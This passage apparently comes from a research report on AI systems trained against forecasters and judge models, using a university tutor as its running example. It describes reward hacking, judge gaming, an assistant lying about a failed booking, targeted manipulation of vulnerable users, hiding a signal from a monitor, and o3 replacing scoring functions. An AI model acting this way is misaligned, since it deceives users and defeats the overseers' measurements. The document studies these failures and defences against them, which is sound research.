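A third defence penalizes the policy for moving away from an earlier one that people already trust. Developers usually measure the distance with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two policies choose replies with the same probabilities and grows as they differ. If the penalty is β times this divergence, the best policy chooses each reply with a probability proportional to

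(its probability under the old policy) × exp(predicted value/β).

Suppose 89.9% of the old tutor's replies are ordinary and give the student a 60% chance of passing. Another 10% are excellent explanations that give a 70% chance. The predictor estimates both correctly. The remaining 0.1% are hints that give a 50% chance, but the predictor estimates 95%.

| Penalty β | Excellent explanations | Misleading hints | Predicted chance of passing | Real chance of passing |
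|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | 0.1% | 61.0% | 61.0% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 0.5% | 61.7% | 61.5% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 3% | 63.2% | 62.0% |
| 0.05 | 27% | 40% | 76.7% | 58.7% |
| 0.02 | almost none | almost 100% | 95.0% | 50.0% |

A strong penalty prevents the collapse, but it also prevents most of the possible gain, since using only excellent explanations would give 70%. The developer can't use the predicted column to choose the right β, because it keeps rising as the results get worse.

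The penalty for diverging from the old policy also fails when the predictor's errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then reach any predicted value with almost no divergence, by very occasionally producing a reply that the predictor enormously overrates. Capping the reward prevents this.

Theory helps little in setting the limit. Luo and colleagues give a version of the simulation lemma with an extra term for the trained policy's distance from the policy that collected the data. If D is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any situation, the term is 2√2 × R√D/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, a divergence of only 0.0001 allows an error of 2.8 against a maximum return of 10.

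Rajeswaran and colleagues suggest changing the policy a little, collecting real data with it, refitting the world model, and repeating. Their policies learned well from relatively little data in simulated control tasks, where new data are available immediately. The university could likewise collect new data and refit its weekly world model after each small change to the tutor.

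## Whether a system trained against a forecaster learns to game it

Some of a forecaster's errors exist before training starts, but a policy can also cause new ones. A policy games a forecaster when it raises the forecast without improving the outcome. It needs no plan to deceive, because training reinforces whatever happens to score well. The university's tutor could do this in three ways:

- It could move to cases the forecaster misjudges, such as a new kind of hint that the forecaster overrates.
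- It could shape what the forecaster reads. If former students who wrote "I understand now" usually passed, the tutor could learn to get every student to write it.
- It could cooperate with the forecaster. If both are copies of one model, the tutor might use wording that its copy answers with a high forecast.

Experiments have produced the first two many times. The evidence for the third is much thinner.

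### Fireballs that never came

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded 10,000 games in which a random player dodged fireballs in a scene based on the video game Doom. They trained a world model on the recordings, then trained a small policy entirely inside it. The policy earned a point for each time step it survived, up to 2,100. In early experiments, it found a way of moving that often kept the simulated monsters from firing, but this doesn't work in the real game.

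The temperature setting controls how random the world model's predictions are. Ha and Schmidhuber trained one policy at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score in the world model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the policies with near-perfect simulated scores had learned nothing useful. Adding randomness to the simulation made the tricks unreliable, so dodging became the better strategy, but too much randomness made the simulated game too hard to learn from.

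At the temperature in the top row, the monsters never fired whatever the policy did, so that row isn't really an example of gaming. Finding the best temperature, 1.15, also took real games, which last a minute at most. The exam results used to judge a tutor take a year.

### Reward that rises and then falls

Developers often train language models on the scores of a reward model, which predicts which of two replies a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this training continues. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of replies, then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

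The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one. The gold score followed

d(α − βd) when the policy picked the best of n replies, and

d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects the early gain and β how quickly gaming erodes it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). If the curves hold that far, the gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times for reinforcement learning. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n would do best with about 150 candidates.

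Larger reward models gave higher peaks, and so did more data, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between predicted and gold scores was about the same for both. So the more capable policy didn't game the reward model more, at least across these two sizes.

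If training had only selected replies that the reward model happened to overrate by moderate amounts, the gold score would have kept rising, but more slowly than predicted. It fell instead, so some of the errors must have been extreme, or training must have shifted the replies toward kinds that the reward model could no longer judge accurately.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of preference data. A university therefore can't yet use the number of exam results its forecaster was trained on to calculate how long it can safely train an AI tutor.

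### Misleading the few who can be misled

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to claim the booking had gone through.

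In another setting, users talked about harmful habits they wanted to continue. When users rewarded encouragement, the assistant learned to encourage them. Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of users who rewarded encouragement to 2%. The assistant learned to recognize these users from details about their personality and encouraged them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, this model looked no different from the original. Reading conversations at random would also be a weak check, because a sample of 100 would contain two of the targeted users on average and none 13% of the time. A tutor could exploit a forecaster in the same way if the forecaster overrated the tutor's effect on one small group of students, and that error would hardly change the forecaster's average accuracy.

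The researchers also had another language model remove conversations it considered harmful before each round of training. This helped in several settings. In the booking task, however, the assistant stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. The users were simulated, so the experiments couldn't measure how many real people would reward such behaviour, but the result at 2% suggests that a small share would be enough for an assistant to learn it.

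### Are stronger predictors harder to game?

Recent experiments mostly use judge models. These grade replies instead of forecasting events, but their grades play the same part in training.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school mathematics problems. The judges saw each problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer. The table gives results for the smallest policy, which got 33% of the test problems right before training. The last column gives the increase in the share of wrong answers the judge accepted, as a percentage of the largest possible increase.

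| Judge | Answers accepted, before and after | Correct after training | Increase in wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 9% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% → 91% | 25% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 60% → 88% | 30% | 67% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 59% → 94% | 21% | 85% |

The policies wrote fluent solutions with a mistake in the set-up or the arithmetic, not nonsense that happened to fool the judge. Within each family of models, larger judges accepted fewer of these solutions, but acceptance varied widely among judges of similar size from different families. Training on the correct answers didn't measurably improve this small policy either, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges. But that training didn't make it much worse, so the large declines under the weaker judges look like the effect of gaming.

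A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a less reliable guide to whether a policy will exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared a judge trained to check mathematics with the general model it came from. The specialist was more accurate on the policy's own answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the general model in only one. The specialist accepted two kinds of empty answer on more than 60% of problems, while the general model accepted them on 13% and 37%.

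Lyu and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = replies per training step × how often the policy produces a trick × how often the judge accepts it.

Suppose the tutor writes 256 replies per step. If 1% contain a misleading hint that the forecaster overrates 80% of the time, training rewards about two such replies per step. A trick that always works but appears in only 0.1% of replies is rewarded about once every four steps, so the tutor will probably learn the hint first. In the main experiments, exposure identified the first trick exploited in all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, while the judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in six.

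Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Under the standard form of GRPO, a rewarded reply gets an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one of eight to earn a reward, but about 0.54 if six of the eight do. A trick is therefore reinforced most when honest attempts usually fail, which for a tutor would be with its weakest students.

Lyu and colleagues added the tricks to the policy's earlier training data because the policy rarely wrote them on its own. Without this step, it exploited nothing within 300 training steps. One judge almost never accepted the tricks, and the policy did not exploit it in any run.

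Longer training gave a less reassuring result in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to agree with it. Policies trained against the judges that gave a score immediately eventually earned nearly perfect scores from them, but the large model rated these policies increasingly badly. Larger judges delayed the decline without preventing it.

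Other judges were trained on the large model's reasoning, and they reasoned before giving a score. Policies trained against these judges also received rising scores from the large model. But one policy had learned to refuse the user's request and surround the refusal with text that persuaded the judge it was appropriate. The researchers found this strategy in all 100 examples they inspected. Rewriting the large model's instructions to target this strategy didn't help. The strategy also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time, a higher score than Gemini 2.5 received.

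Stronger predictors are often gamed later or less deeply, but only if they make fewer mistakes on replies the policy can learn to write. Measuring agreement on ordinary replies can't establish this. One judge without reasoning agreed with the large model more closely than one of the reasoning judges did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect), and training against either judge produced a bad policy.

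### The case that a helper will be exploited

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR AI, argues that results like these should be expected. Many plans for aligning an AI system use helper models to train or check it. According to the essay, every current machine learning system that solves a difficult task has weaknesses that a moderately well-resourced attacker can find. If a helper provides the training reward, training also rewards the main system for finding the helper's weaknesses.

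The essay's main evidence comes from the board game Go. Researchers trained an attacker against KataGo, a program far better than any human, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97% of its games. Letting KataGo search further ahead helped, but a later attacker still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. One would expect Go programs to be unusually robust because they train against opponents trying to beat them, whereas a forecaster trained on past students has had no such training.

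This is good evidence that weaknesses exist, but training a tutor won't necessarily find one. The Go attackers trained only to beat a fixed opponent. A tutor starts out as a reasonable teacher, and real improvements in its teaching also raise its reward. Wang's 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge still rejected about half of the wrong answers at the end of training.

FAR AI concedes that the risk can be reduced. A helper that keeps learning during training may be able to correct itself if people notice the exploit in time. Developers can also limit what the policy knows about the helper. A helper that only evaluates the finished system is much safer, because it gives the policy no reward to pursue. When outcomes come late, continued learning is the weakest of these protections, since people may not notice the exploit until the outcomes arrive.

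### Rewarding foresight alone

A developer can also restrict which tricks a policy has a reason to learn. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for rewards that come later, so the policy can learn to set up a high score several steps ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that removes this credit. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step, the policy learns to maximize

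immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the overseer's own prediction of how useful the action will be later. What in fact happens later never affects the reward for that action.

Suppose the tutor's forecaster reads the whole conversation at the end. In an early reply, the tutor suggests that the student post only answers they are sure of. The forecaster then sees no wrong answers and predicts an 85% chance of passing instead of 70%. Ordinary training would give the early reply credit for the 15-point increase. Under MONA, the reply gets credit only if the overseer, reading it at the time, predicts that it will help the student learn.

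Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and its second reward depended on passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward but did better on hidden, high-quality tests.
- A language model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The data were rigged so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed it. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.
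- In a simple grid world, an agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole while a camera watched. Agents trained to plan far enough ahead learned to block the camera and score twice. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended.

Both methods used the same rewards in each comparison, so the improvement came from removing credit for later rewards. However, the settings were deliberately simple, and each language-model task had only two steps.

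MONA can't prevent gaming that works in a single step. A tutor could still write one persuasive reply that misleads the overseer. A system trained with MONA also misses good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players, who understood how good it was only after the game. Because MONA loses such strategies, the researchers recommend it for much more capable future systems rather than current ones.

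In another experiment on the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's prediction with a simulated outcome, produced by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision. The policy again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the fixed copy responded to it. Rewarding a tutor's reply by simulating the following weeks could cause the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prefer an overseer's foresight to ratings made after a simulated outcome, the method Liang and colleagues used to reduce flattery in shopping chatbots. That method makes a single false claim less rewarding, whereas MONA removes the reward for a trick spread over several steps.

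A prediction market could supply the approval, since its prices would be available before the outcome. But traders in the loan task might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score. The price would then reward the trick even though the overseer never understood it. More generally, traders can correctly predict that a plan will succeed by the official measure without any one of them knowing why. Farquhar and colleagues include markets among the acceptable sources of approval but rank them as less safe than the overseer's own judgement. That ranking seems right, because MONA's protection comes from the overseer understanding the plan, which an accurate market price doesn't require.

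### When the forecaster has a reason to help

In the loan experiment, the fixed copy helped the policy without gaining anything from it. A forecaster that learns from its own rewards might also benefit from cooperating with the policy. The risk is greatest if the forecaster's score depends on other forecasts. In the recursive method, each forecast in a chain predicts the next, and only the last is scored against the real result. Suppose a student has a 60% chance of passing and all twelve forecasts in a chain are 0.9. The first eleven receive no penalty because each matches the next exactly. The twelfth is penalized for the exaggeration by an average of (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, while a tutor trained on these forecasts gets a high reward at every stage.

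Arun warns against using recursive forecasts as a training reward because the forecaster might collude with its later selves in this way, and because a policy trained for any measurable long-term result may learn to falsify the measurement. Arun is uncertain how serious the collusion would be, because a forecaster can't easily influence the world by answering one question repeatedly. It would be easier if people acted on the answers. The final result also gives the last forecaster a reason to stop colluding, which should keep earlier ones honest if they expect this.

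Deliberate cooperation would also require the policy to know what the forecaster scores highly. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tested something similar by showing a trained policy 441 pairs of plans and asking which plan in each pair the simulator that scored them would rate higher. The policy couldn't reliably tell. This is some evidence that the policy hadn't simply learned what the simulator rewards, but a model can pick up a habit in training without being able to describe it, as the loan summaries suggest.

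Using different models for the tutor and the forecaster, and scoring the forecaster only on real results, would remove most of the opportunity.

### Hiding the policy's words from the forecaster

If the policy learns to persuade the forecaster, the developer can show the forecaster the facts without the policy's account of them. This is easier for a shopping chatbot than for a tutor, whose explanations affect the outcome directly.

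A separate model could reduce each conversation to a record with fixed fields, such as the topics covered, the number of hints and the problems the student solved alone. The tutor must not write this record, because the loan model was able to convey so much in a summary. But the record would leave out differences in the quality of explanations, which would make the forecaster less accurate.

Hiding too much from the forecaster creates a different way to game it. The booking assistant could lie about the failed booking because its users saw only what it said. The forecaster should therefore see as much as possible of the student's unaided work and as little as possible of what the tutor wrote about it. Even the student's own words aren't reliable evidence if the tutor can prompt them.

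A fixed record blocks tricks of wording, because a forecaster that never sees the phrasing can't reward it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated improvement process that made a change to an agent's instructions that matched the judge's phrasing and improved the score but added nothing of substance.

### A forecaster held out of training

A second forecaster can reveal gaming if training never uses its scores. The developer trains the tutor against the first forecaster and periodically uses the second to score the same replies. If the first forecaster's scores keep rising while the second's level off or fall, the tutor is probably exploiting the first.

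Checking with a second predictor can work well when the two models have different weaknesses. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), the tricks a policy learned against a 3-billion-parameter judge were less effective against Claude Opus 4.5, which had no part in training. FAR AI's Go attack won only about 3% of its games against a different program, Leela Zero. Wang found that wrong answers that fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge at all, but answers that fooled the larger Qwen judges sometimes did. A second predictor may therefore be most likely to miss the exploits that fool a better first predictor.

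The check can fail badly, as it did when the refusals fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. gpt-oss-120b's failure is easier to explain, because the training judges had learned from its reasoning and probably inherited its weaknesses. GPT-4.1 had no such connection to the judges. A person reading a few dozen replies would have noticed the problem at once. For the tutor, a second forecaster should differ from the first in its data and in what it reads, for example by using only closed-book test results. Someone should also read the replies with the highest forecasts.

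The second forecaster loses its value if developers consult it too often. Each time they use its score to keep or abandon a run, they select for tutors that fool both forecasters. FAR AI raises the same concern about any test that decides whether training continues. After a few games, a human player on FAR AI's team could adapt the Go attack to beat Leela Zero often.

### Retraining the forecaster and stopping early

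Once developers discover a trick, they can add examples of it to the forecaster's training data. This worked for Gul and colleagues, whose simulated users stayed far more realistic when the researchers retrained the detector every 25 steps. But they had plenty of real human messages to train it on, whereas a tutor's developer may have no correct labels for the new hints until students take the exam.

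Blocking one trick can also lead the policy to another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with a particular trick blocked, and the policy exploited a different one each time. In the dialogue experiments, a reward that discouraged overlong replies led to new tricks. Developers can at least decide what to fix first by sampling the untrained policy and estimating each trick's exposure. Lyu and colleagues correctly predicted the next trick this way in three of the four runs.

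A repaired predictor also needs testing on fresh cases. The judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 examples used to adjust it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

The remaining option is to stop training before gaming outweighs the real improvement. Penalizing the system for moving away from its original policy has much the same effect. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty made the gold score level off sooner but didn't improve the score at any given distance from that policy. Liu and colleagues found that it didn't stop systems from gaming judges that scored replies without reasoning first.

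It's hard to know when to stop training. *SimHack* (2026) shows that the same initial policy can start gaming at very different times depending on the training settings, so a number of steps that was safe in one run may not be in the next. The held-out score can also mislead. In the experiments with reasoning judges, it climbed fastest after 700 to 1,000 steps, when the policies had probably learned to game it.

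The university could instead save several versions of the tutor during training and assign each to a random group of students. A closed-book test a week later would show after which version students stopped learning more, even if the forecast was still rising. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, about 200 students per version would be enough to detect a three-point difference at two standard errors.

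## Forecasts of measurements that can be falsified

When a tutor exploits a forecaster's mistakes, the exam results eventually reveal those mistakes. But even an accurate forecaster can mislead, because it learns from recorded exam marks and so predicts the marks that will be recorded, whether or not they are genuine.

Suppose students who get honest teaching have a 65% chance of passing. If the tutor instead obtains next year's questions and drills its students on them, their chance of a recorded pass rises to 95%, but only 50% of them could pass an equivalent exam with new questions. A perfectly accurate forecaster would give the tutor a reward of 0.95 for drilling students on the leaked questions and 0.65 for teaching honestly, and a year later the marks would match both forecasts.

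This is measurement tampering, which means making the measurements look good without making the outcome good. Improving the forecaster can make the problem worse. A crude forecaster trained on years without tampering might not predict that a leak would lead to high marks, but a better one probably would.

### The diamond and the camera

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) described this problem in a 2021 report on "eliciting latent knowledge". In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Developers train a predictor to forecast what the vault's camera will show, then search for actions that lead to a good-looking video. One plan keeps a thief out, while another lets the thief in and puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predictor correctly forecasts the same video for both plans.

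The predictor probably has to represent the picture in its internal calculations to predict the video under the second plan. GreaterWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* summarizes the open problem as how to train the predictor to report such facts when no camera shows them.

Developers could add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

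- A direct translator reports what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe.

A direct translator reports what the AI knows, while a human simulator reports what a person would believe from the camera footage. Both give the same answers whenever the footage is accurate, so developers can't use accurate footage to tell which one they have. ARC's *ELK prize results* compares a world where a diamond is safe with one where a hacked camera hides its theft. The observations are identical, so the human simulator gives the same answer in both.

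Undetected tampering in the training data makes the problem worse because it leads training to favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If a hacked camera fooled the people who wrote the answers, only the human simulator matches those answers. The university could stage some leaks and label them correctly, but its reporter might then learn to recognize only the kinds of leak that somebody had thought to stage.

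### Testing whether a model can detect tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned this problem into an experiment with four datasets. Each case has several yes-or-no measurements of one outcome. In trusted cases, which are simple enough for people to understand, every measurement is correct. In untrusted cases, some or all of the measurements may be wrong, and the detector is trained without the true outcomes. When all the measurements are positive, the detector must tell whether the outcome is good (a real positive) or bad (a fake positive).

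| Dataset | True outcome | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a diamond is still in a simulated vault after a program runs | The vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and its printed contents |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story meets its profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records |
| Text properties | Whether a text meets a condition that triggers three edits | Positive emotions, predictions and a film reference in the edited text |
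| Function correctness | Whether a program does what its description asks | Five to ten test cases |

In one diamond program, a robber takes the diamond and a rock of equal hardness remains. Other code has already made the vault report the right shine and contents, so all three measurements are positive. Each version of this dataset has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training programs, and 40% of the untrusted programs are real positives while 10% are fake positives. For the stories dataset, GPT-4 supplied both the measurements and the "true" outcome, so that dataset tests agreement with GPT-4's judgement.

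Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements. For most of their detection methods, they then added a probe, a simple linear formula applied to the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a case).

- **Trusted probe.** This learns from trusted cases whether all the measurements are positive, in the hope that it picks up the true outcome.
- **Evidence of tampering.** This learns to separate trusted cases from untrusted ones whose measurements contradict each other. The idea is that failed tampering, which changes only some measurements, may look like successful tampering inside the model.
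- **Dirtiness.** This learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the guess that fake positives look stranger than real ones.
- **Concept erasure.** This removes from the activations the direction that shows whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted cases.
- **Exclusion fine-tuning.** This retrains the whole model. It leaves out the untrusted cases with all-positive measurements when teaching the model to predict whether every measurement is positive, because those cases include the fakes.

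They compared these methods with simple baselines, such as training the model only on trusted cases. The upper bound came from a model trained on the true answers, which developers wouldn't have in practice. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen real positive ranks above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

On the diamond programs, the tampering-evidence probe scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Performance was similar on programs with actions held out of training. The paper describes these methods as close to the upper bound in one place and not close in another.

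The other datasets were harder. On the stories, the tampering-evidence probe did best but fell well short of a nearly perfect upper bound, and some methods ranked fakes above real successes. The same probe helped less on text properties. No method beat the simple baselines on function correctness.

These differences make sense if detectors rely on failed attempts. When one diamond sensor contradicts another, somebody has probably interfered. But a wrong program can pass some tests and fail others without any interference. Roger and colleagues aren't sure whether the poor results come from weak methods or unrealistic datasets.

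Even with a score of 0.93, a detector whose threshold lets through 5% of the fakes would also reject about a third of the real successes, assuming its outputs for real and fake positives follow bell curves of equal width. In the diamond data, this would reduce fakes from 20% of the apparent successes to about 2%. However, a policy trained on the remaining data would still earn rewards for the tampering that the detector misses. Roger and colleagues used fixed datasets and never trained a policy to evade their detectors. *The Obfuscation Atlas* later found that training against such a detector can produce either an honest model or one that hides its deception.

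### Probes and easy cases in later tests

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a cleaner test of whether a model's activations contain the truth when its answer is wrong. They trained models to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule if it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, the faulty rule was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

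They then trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The best probe recovered 75% of the gap in AUROC between following Bob's rule and knowing the truth. This is encouraging for the tutor because people could check easy cases and use them to train a probe for hard ones. An anomaly detector, which flags activations unlike those in trusted cases, distinguished Bob's questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

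That second result was probably too optimistic. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, point out that a detector could succeed just by distinguishing Alice from other names. When they used 32 names and tested on new ones, detection got harder on most tasks. The best average scores were 0.936 for one model and 0.791 for another, and no detector worked across all models and tasks.

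Those best scores also came from detectors that could study the unlabelled test cases beforehand. This suits a developer who collects suspicious cases and improves the detector over time. Scores were somewhat lower when detectors had to catch tampering the first time it happened. The university would often face this harder task, since its first leak might affect a whole year's exam.

Another approach, from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), uses no labels. It reached 80% accuracy on a task where people reached 60%, matching a model trained on correct answers. But it can't find a concept that isn't prominent in the model. For example, it couldn't discover that the researchers secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun.

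*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches under less favourable conditions and found no technique reliable. On mathematics problems, adding a character who agreed with one of the solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points, while changing the tense of a solution usually lowered it by less than two. When judging whether political statements were true, most methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. This is close to ARC's worry, because a probe meant to detect the truth can instead detect what somebody believes.

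Rare tampering was also hard to detect. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, only one method scored above 0.75 at ranking safe commands above malicious ones. This was a probe trained on a separate set of easy questions, which scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Larger models may therefore make easy cases more useful, though one comparison is weak evidence. Canavan and colleagues also warn that these methods can fail without developers noticing, because developers would use them where they have no correct answers to check against.

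### Recorded cases

AI systems already interfere with scores that arrive within minutes. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, which evaluates AI systems, describes several cases involving OpenAI's o3. When asked to write very fast code, o3 instead searched the running program for the answer that the scorer had already computed, then disabled the step needed for accurate timing. On another task, it redefined equality so that any answer would count as correct. On a third, it replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

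METR found such behaviour in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common in a second set, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring function there, and it occurred in every run of one task in that set. METR asked o3 ten times whether one such plan fitted the user's intentions, and o3 answered no every time.

More recent figures show that reward hacking persists. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects several cases from 2026. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Anthropic's models programming tasks with tests that no correct solution could pass, so every pass involved cheating.

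| System | What it did | How often | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Cheated on a task presented as medical research | 14 of 20 runs | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried to cheat, for example by stealing the grading rubric | About 80% of attempts on an early set of tasks | Rogero, from METR |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | Retrieved a known solution instead of deriving one | 63% of successful solutions | Rogero, from Cursor |
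| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Wrote code to fit a false test | 39 of 180 runs (21.7%) | Ghosh |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Wrote code to fit a false test | 5 of 180 runs (2.8%) | Ghosh |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Wrote code to fit a false test | 2 of 120 runs (1.7%) | Ghosh |

These rates aren't comparable, because the tasks and definitions differ and researchers designed some of the tasks to tempt the models. Only some of the cases involve altering a measurement. In Ghosh's experiments, the models could edit the tests, but none of the cheats relied on this because adding a special case to the code was enough.

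The closest parallel to a leaked exam is *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026). Gui blocked network access and removed later versions of the software, so the models had no answer to find. Nearly every model still searched for the official fix or hidden tests, mostly on the hardest problems. Training may encourage this behavior. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that using reinforcement learning to train models to reason made them exploit flaws in tasks substantially more often. *SpecBench* (2026) cites an experiment in which cheating examples made up 1% of the data in an earlier stage of training and led to widespread cheating later.

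Telling a model not to cheat has had mixed results. In METR's test, o3 cheated in 80% of runs both with the original prompt and when told not to cheat, and in 95% when told to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. With 20 runs per prompt, the difference could be due to chance. In Ghosh's experiments, one sentence telling Sonnet 5.5 not to write special cases for the tests cut its cheating from 22 of 60 tasks to one. The models and tasks differ, so it isn't clear whether newer models follow such instructions better or Ghosh's instruction was more specific.

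### Several independent measurements

The university could combine the exam with an oral test by an outside examiner and marks from a later course. If a tutor had an independent 10% chance of falsifying each one, it would falsify all three only 0.1% of the time. But if the exam and the oral test draw on the same list of questions, one leak falsifies both. Combining measurements therefore helps most when no single act can change them all.

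Extra measurements also produce the contradictions used to train tampering detectors. For example, if a student scores 95% on the exam but can't answer basic questions aloud, the university has a reason to investigate.

But these contradictions appear only after the exam. Suppose the tutor leaks questions a week before the exam, eleven months after training ended. Training could still have rewarded the habits that led to the leak, because the forecaster read the early conversations and correctly predicted high marks. Nobody had falsified anything during training, so comparing the measurements available then would have shown no problem. Having the forecaster predict all three results would help only if the tutor couldn't falsify at least one of them.

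Roger and colleagues suggest running a tampering detector on the predicted measurements before anyone carries out the action. Their methods need neither the final measurements nor the action. For the tutor, a probe would examine the forecaster's activations and flag a predicted high mark that seemed to depend on a leak. Of these measures, only this one could work during training. It relies on the forecaster representing the future leak in a form the probe can recognize, and it could fail when needed if the forecaster and the policy cooperate.

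### Costly spot checks

Checking a few cases thoroughly can reveal what ordinary measurements miss. The university could randomly select students after the exam and have two teachers test each of them at length with new questions. If 1% of students had seen leaked questions, a random sample of 100 would include none of them about 37% of the time. Sampling 300 students would reduce this to about 5%.

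Checks can also deter cheating. When Ghosh added a sentence saying that a person would review the work, the number of tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 cheated fell from 22 of 60 to 6. If the checks affect the reward, rarer checks require a larger penalty. In the leak example, if checks covered 5% of students and detected every leak among them, the penalty would have to be more than five times the reward for a certain pass.

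METR warns that penalizing detected cheating also teaches a model to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. It suggests using the results of the checks to fix the measurement. For the university, that would mean replacing the leaked questions.

A check a year later can't supply today's reward, though, so the developer would need to forecast its result. Even a perfect forecast would show only whether the teachers will catch the leak. A tutor that could hide a leak from them would still get a high reward.

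An AI judge makes wider checks practical. In Ghosh's tests, a judge model caught all 55 cheats, while fixed rules caught 27. It wrongly flagged at most 5 of 202 honest passes, and some of those involved real rule-breaking. However, these cheats were undisguised, and when Ghosh asked for a final report, the special case was disclosed in all 55. A tutor trained for months against the same judge might disclose less.

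### Measurements the policy can't reach

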